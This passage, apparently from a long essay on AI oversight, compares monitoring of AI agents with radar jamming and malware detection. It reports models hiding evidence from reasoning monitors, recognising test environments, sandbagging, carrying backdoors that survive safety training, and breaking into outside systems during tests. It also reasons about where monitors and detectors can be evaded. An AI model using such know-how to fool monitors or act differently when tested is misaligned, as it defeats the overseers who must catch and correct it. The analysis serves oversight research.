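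To update a monitor quickly, developers also need to know what went wrong. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and that changes in the model's design were not responsible. Engineers can quickly fix a monitor that misses a known trick, but they may not be able to restore evidence that the model no longer produces.

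### Review capacity

Many of the Hugging Face agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the agents left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. Hall and Thompson report that METR's team spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material and was still unsure how far to trust the results.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

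Checking every token makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one token in a million, and its errors are independent. A harmless transcript of a million tokens would then have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious tokens close together, but that makes brief misconduct easier to miss.

If each alert takes 30 minutes to handle, a team on duty around the clock can handle 48 a day. A million harmless runs a day would produce 100 alerts even if only one in 10,000 reached a person. Bombers got through the Himmelbett boxes whenever the controller was busy. Under OpenAI's rule, however, staff should pause any activity they cannot clear in time, so too many alarms would stop legitimate work instead of letting misconduct through. But a team that had stopped work for dozens of false alarms might start dismissing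 alerts too easily.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Spending more can pay for additional AI reviewers, but they may also miss what the first ones missed.

### How anyone knows that a monitor works

When a monitor raises no alarms, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing their misconduct. Price found the same difficulty with the jamming of X-Gerät. British intelligence credited the jamming with defeating raids that had mostly failed for other reasons.

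Reviewers can check a monitor by reading a random sample of the transcripts it has cleared, but when misconduct is rare, they have to read a great many. If they read *n* transcripts and find no misconduct, the true rate among cleared transcripts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean transcripts, there could still be 1,000 bad ones in every million. To establish that the monitor was missing no more than five in a million, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 and find no misconduct. These figures assume that reviewers recognize misconduct whenever they read it.

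Planting known misconduct takes less work. If a monitor catches 285 of 300 planted cases, its hit rate on cases of that kind is 95%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. But the testers can plant only what they have thought of, and an agent told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real but include only misconduct that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover misconduct that has not happened yet, and audits can find misconduct that nobody thought to simulate.

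Anthropic's search illustrates the problem with recorded incidents. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a group of transcripts with internet access. The company found a fourth break-in when it gathered records for METR. The larger search found all four again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but a method that caught half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

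Outside checks depend on what the company lets testers see. Rein and Kaufman (2026) had three weeks of access to OpenAI's code, monitor instructions and staff, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports gaps in the monitors' coverage. AISI had less access when it tested Astra. OpenAI gives outside users summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in some long cybersecurity tests.

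Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

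Anthropic's report also starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm from a particular model, but the next model may not have the same limits. AISI's estimate of what OpenAI's models could do without written reasoning rose almost ninefold between Sol and Astra. A similar jump in Anthropic's models would remove much of the reason for METR's agreement, even if Anthropic's monitors worked as well as before.

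## Whether the argument from radar to AI holds

A monitor that catches one model's misconduct may miss the next model's. The history of radar suggests this would be normal, since most advantages in radar were temporary. But that history is evidence about AI only if radar and AI are alike in the ways that made those advantages temporary.

### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. One thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the other thing plausibly has that feature too. Applied to radar and AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

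1. Contests over radar and radio showed certain patterns, mainly a lead that passed back and forth while both sides spent more.
2. Identifiable features of those contests caused the patterns.
3. AI oversight, meaning the use of watermarks, detectors and monitors, shares those features.
4. Contests over AI oversight will therefore show the same patterns.

The conclusion could be false even if every premise is true, because AI might have some further feature that changes the result. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set two conditions for arguments by analogy. The shared features must cause the pattern and not just accompany it, and the two cases must have no known essential difference. Some promising analogies fail. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and looked for a vibrating fork's frequencies in the light atoms emit, but quantum mechanics later explained that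 light in an entirely different way.

An analogy can also show that an idea is worth investigating without showing that it is probable. Radar history is enough to support the claim that developers should expect their sensors to lose effectiveness and should check for it. Predicting that a new monitor will last six weeks because the Excalibur shell did would require much more evidence.

### Few cases, often dramatic ones

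The best-documented contests are the German beams over Britain, the bombing of Germany, the air war over North Vietnam and the war in Ukraine. If these four were a random sample and all of them escalated, the share of all such contests that escalate could still be as low as 47% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, four randomly chosen contests would all escalate about one time in 20.

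The historical cases are not a random sample either. Historians prefer contests with sudden reversals to ones in which little happened. No enemy ever jammed Britain's Type 85 radars in war, for example, so there are no losses to count.

The same bias can affect which raids a writer picks from a campaign. Someone who knew only about the raid on Bochum in November 1944, which had heavy losses, would badly misjudge the state of the German defences. The Government of Canada's *Armageddon over Germany* lists it with three attacks on Cologne, which involved 2,031 sorties and met almost no opposition, and one on Düsseldorf, where losses on 992 sorties were under 2%.

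Participants also wrote part of the history. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, finds that accounts of British scientific intelligence relied "almost entirely on the memories" of Jones. Goodchild checked Jones's version of the beams and the radio war against wartime documents, and argues that the work involved many more people than readers had assumed.

The loss figures weaken some of these objections. Bomber Command recorded its quiet raids as well as its disasters, and average losses over several months still rise and fall. Memoirs also affect explanations more than counts, such as the twelve bombers that failed to return from the first raid with Window. It is therefore fairly certain that these campaigns showed the patterns, but nobody knows how common the patterns are in contests that attracted less attention.

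### Fuel, numbers and territory

The causes of the patterns are harder to establish, because other things changed at the same time as the electronics. Germany's loss of fuel, pilots and territory in 1944 and North Vietnam's shortage of missiles in December 1972 could each have reduced bomber losses in a way that looked like the effect of jamming.

However, such setbacks mostly help to explain who won, not why both sides kept adapting. Lack of fuel doesn't explain why German controllers turned to a running commentary within weeks of Window, or why North Vietnamese crews began aiming by eye when the Americans jammed their tracking beams. Each reply got around the specific problem the countermeasure had caused.

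The Post Mortem trials and the first night Window was used also came close to isolating the effect of the electronics. A radar's advantage at close range follows from geometry, so it doesn't depend on historical examples.

The causal premise is therefore well supported for single measures over days or weeks. The support is much weaker for whole campaigns, because nobody has separated the effect of jamming from the effects of everything else. A forecast about years of AI oversight would have to rely on the evidence from campaigns.

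### How AI differs from radio

Radio waves spread according to the same physical laws today as in 1940, but no similar law determines how much a model's writing reveals about its origin or how much its reasoning reveals about its plans.

Some of radar's advantages, such as the gain from adding up independent readings, came from statistics, which applies to AI without any analogy. The quantities in the calculations, such as how much AI writing differs from human writing, can change. They changed for radar too when stealth made echoes fainter, but the radar equations stayed the same.

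Another difference is that states adapt through organisations, which can be slow, as the long British argument over Window showed. A model can learn to evade a monitor during training without any such argument, and without anyone deciding that it should.

Organisations still make many of the decisions in contests over AI, since companies sell rewording tools and developers choose how to train models and when to release them. Sensing and jamming can also develop without organisations, as when tiger moths jam the sonar of bats. Natural selection, like training, keeps what works without planning ahead. The sequence of measure and countermeasure may therefore carry over to trained models, but the timing probably does not, because we can't learn from air forces or moths how quickly a model can change during training.

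The most serious difference is that models grow more capable between rounds. A developer can also build the monitor from the newest model, so the monitor and the agent might stay as evenly matched as the equal powers in Richardson's equations. But a newer monitor doesn't help if a more capable agent leaves less evidence to read, as GPT-6 Astra often did. The nearest precedent is stealth, which also reduced the signal at its source and kept its advantage for years.

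One difference favours the sensing side. A developer can retrain an agent so that it has less misconduct to hide, whereas an air defence could not change what enemy pilots intended to do. If that kind of training becomes reliable, the contest over monitors might end because agents have little misconduct left to hide, and no radar contest ended that way.

### A second history: computer viruses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the guideline that an argument is stronger when several analogies support the same conclusion. The detection of malware (software written to do harm) is another long contest between sensing and evasion. Like AI oversight, it takes place in software, so neither side has to build an aircraft or a radar.

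Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes the early contest between virus writers and antivirus researchers from the researchers' side. The first viruses made identical copies of themselves, so a scanner could search files for a sequence of bytes that every copy shared. Virus writers then encrypted most of the virus, leaving only a short routine to decrypt it. Scanners searched for that routine instead, but a shorter sequence was more likely to appear in harmless programs, so false alarms increased.

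The next viruses produced a different decryption routine for every infection. Some could generate billions of billions of billions of versions, and researchers had to write special detection programs by hand. In the mid-1990s antivirus companies began running each suspect program inside a simulated computer and waiting for the virus to decrypt itself, which it had to do before it could spread. Researchers could then add detection of a new virus of this kind to a scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

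A virus could not do its work without producing a signal, just as bomber crews could not use H2S radar to find a target without producing one, and this method exploited that weakness. But the scanner could not run each program indefinitely. Nachenberg estimated that running each one for five minutes would catch almost all such viruses but make the scanner too slow for most users.

Malware writers later responded with programs that look for signs of a test environment and behave harmlessly if they find any. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 samples of Windows malware through a tool that could recognise and get around 53 techniques for avoiding analysis. About 30% of samples from 2016 used at least one, compared with more than 40% of those from 2020. These figures count attempts to avoid analysis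 and don't show how many samples escaped detection. They are also probably too low, since the tool covered only publicly documented techniques.

Malware now tries less often to evade analysis by checking whether it is running on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. Analysts usually run suspect programs on virtual machines, but businesses now run much of their real work on them too, so malware that stayed inactive there would miss many of its victims. Maffia and colleagues think this is probably why the checks declined. Analysts gained an advantage because real targets had come to resemble their test environments, which suggests that AI developers could benefit from making tests resemble real work.

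Computer security may also have gone through regime shifts. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) divides its history into five periods, starting with isolated machines that had little protection. Later periods centred on guarding the edge of a network, detecting intrusions, anticipating attacks and, since about 2020, using AI agents for defence. Older methods remain in use alongside newer ones, as radio drones do in Ukraine. Li and Zhu advocate the newest approach, so their scheme needs the same caution as Clark and Gunzinger's phases of electronic warfare.

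There is less evidence about outcomes. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* repeated a 2012 study after seven years in which phones replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services moved to the cloud. The Light Blue Touchpaper blog's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* says the overall pattern of cybercrime was "much the same". This is consistent with rising effort and an unchanged outcome, but the study also covers crimes such as payment fraud, so it measures how well malware detection works only indirectly.

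Malware therefore broadly fits the prediction. Neither side won permanently, effort increased, and detection improved most when the evading side had to reveal itself. Malware is not a fully independent test, because it is already famous as an arms race and so is an obvious case to compare. It also weakens any forecast about speed, since a countermeasure that took months in the air war could take hours in software.

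### Programs that behave well when tested

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to malware. It argues that if a program can recognise a test, its behaviour in the test may not show how it will behave elsewhere. It does not argue that agents are malware. Simone Aonzo also worked on the study of 180,000 samples.

They expect this to become plausible when the agent works over many steps, can use tools to examine its surroundings, and is rewarded for appearing safe, either by training or by the prospect of release. Training alone could produce the behaviour, even if the agent has no lasting wish to deceive anyone.

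Their evidence comes from earlier experiments. Simple probes of some open-weight models can distinguish test prompts from real ones, and this ability seems to increase predictably with model size. In other experiments, researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Models have also done badly on purpose in some tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally in others.

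These results show that the parts of an evasive agent can exist, as Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge, but not that agents in ordinary use combine them. A probe can show that a model internally distinguishes tests from real work, but the model may not act on the difference. In malware, by contrast, an author deliberately adds the check for a test environment. Aonzo and colleagues call the struggle over malware "perpetually contested" and expect AI to follow, but they infer this from the history of malware rather than from measurements of AI.

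They recommend running the same task in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs in each of nine versions and 30% in a tenth. Reporting only the average, 4.8%, would hide the much higher rate in the tenth version. They also suggest giving agents realistic services while blocking irreversible actions, treating repeated attempts to examine the environment as a warning sign, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release.

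### Which side can adapt more cheaply

Most research on evasive software lets only one side adapt. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built an adaptive malicious program and a detector, then let variants of the program compete against the defences on an isolated network. When the defences only checked a blacklist, they raised no alerts, so no variant had an advantage over the others. When the defences began to look for unusual behaviour and shut down what they found, they shut down all nine variants. In the fourth generation, after Luo allowed more of the program's design to vary, one variant survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and escaped detection in six rounds of patrols.

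Luo nevertheless argues that three asymmetries favour detection. The defender can learn from recorded activity, in this case 884,000 harmless events, while the attacker learns only from live attempts that might expose it. Luo estimates that the defender therefore learns 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The defender can also use decoys to make a failed attack look successful, much as the British kept transmitting the old Oboe signal for the Germans to jam. Finally, each new version of the detector makes some of what the attacker has learned obsolete.

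The supporting results are mixed. Luo reports a 93% hit rate against the original program and a false-alarm rate of 3.84%. But in a test that switched off parts of the detector one at a time, the complete version had the same hit rate with a false-alarm rate of 24.7%. On public records of simulated attacks, the detector caught between 23% and 87% of malicious events, depending on the machine and the attack. Its false-alarm rate on those records rose from zero during the training period to between 5% and 24% about a week later.

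Luo also says 93% is a minimum that holds however the attacker adapts, because the detector has learned what normal behaviour looks like. But on its own, the part that models normal behaviour caught only 0.4% of the program's activity, and the fourth-generation variant escaped completely. One researcher built both sides, so another attacker might have found other gaps. The experiment is better evidence that a detector can shape how attackers evolve than that detection will win.

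The asymmetry in learning may not apply to AI oversight. Luo notes that it doesn't hold for human intruders, because they can plan an attack without testing every step. A capable AI agent may be able to do the same. Someone disguising AI text can test it on a public detector as often as they like, and a model whose training includes a monitor's verdicts can make an enormous number of attempts without risk. The asymmetry is most likely to hold for a deployed agent that can learn about its monitor only by risking an alarm.

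The sensing side can also prepare by practising against opponents that adapt. In November 2026 Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors of propaganda accounts, then trained new simulated accounts to evade each one. The accounts could vary the emotion and timing of their posts, and whether they wrote a post or shared someone else's. They trained for 100 rounds, from three starting points.

| How the detector was trained | Worst-case miss rate |
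|---|---|
| On archived campaigns only | 0.81 |
| Against one family of adapting accounts | 0.64 |
| Against a varied population in random order | 0.37 |
| Against the varied population, from easiest to hardest | 0.23 |

The detector trained against one family missed 31% of new accounts with the same starting point, but 64% of those with a different one. Practice therefore helped most when the opponents were varied. A developer could train monitors similarly, against evasive models that it never releases, so that the released model doesn't learn to hide from its monitor.

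These miss rates come from a limited attack. The detectors could not respond while the accounts adapted, and the accounts varied the same three things that the opponents in training had varied. A longer attack or an unfamiliar tactic might succeed more often. The best detector also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts in the main tests. If that rate held across a platform where one account in 1,000 spread propaganda, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

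### Radar's advantages in the three AI tools

Whether AI oversight shares the features of radar contests has to be judged separately for each tool. The table lists six features that helped the sensing side in electronic warfare. "Unknown" means the evidence conflicts or the answer depends on something developers have not yet measured well.

| Feature | Watermarks | Detectors | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
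| The evading side must divide its effort among many options | Absent: one thorough rewrite works against every key | Unknown: one rewording tool beat two leading detectors, but another tool failed | Unknown: it depends on how often different monitors miss the same cases |
| Evidence adds up over time | Present: a longer text can make up for light edits | Present: longer texts help, except with people who naturally write like an AI | Unknown: a monitor may misread the same agent in the same way each time |
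| The evading side must expose itself to succeed | Absent: a user can choose a model without a watermark | Absent: a student can get a grade without keeping the AI style | Present: most harmful actions require tools whose use the developer can record |
| The sensing side designs the signal | Present: the developer chooses the mark and the key | Absent: the traces are accidental | Absent: the agent produces the evidence, although training can change it |
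| The evading side can't easily tell whether it has escaped | Present: Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its detector | Absent: people can test their text on commercial detectors | Unknown: it depends on how much the monitor's verdicts affect training |
| The sensing side can update quickly | Present: a provider can change the key or method, although this won't stop rewriting | Present: developers can generate samples as soon as they have access to a new model | Present: a developer can change the monitor and pause the agent meanwhile |
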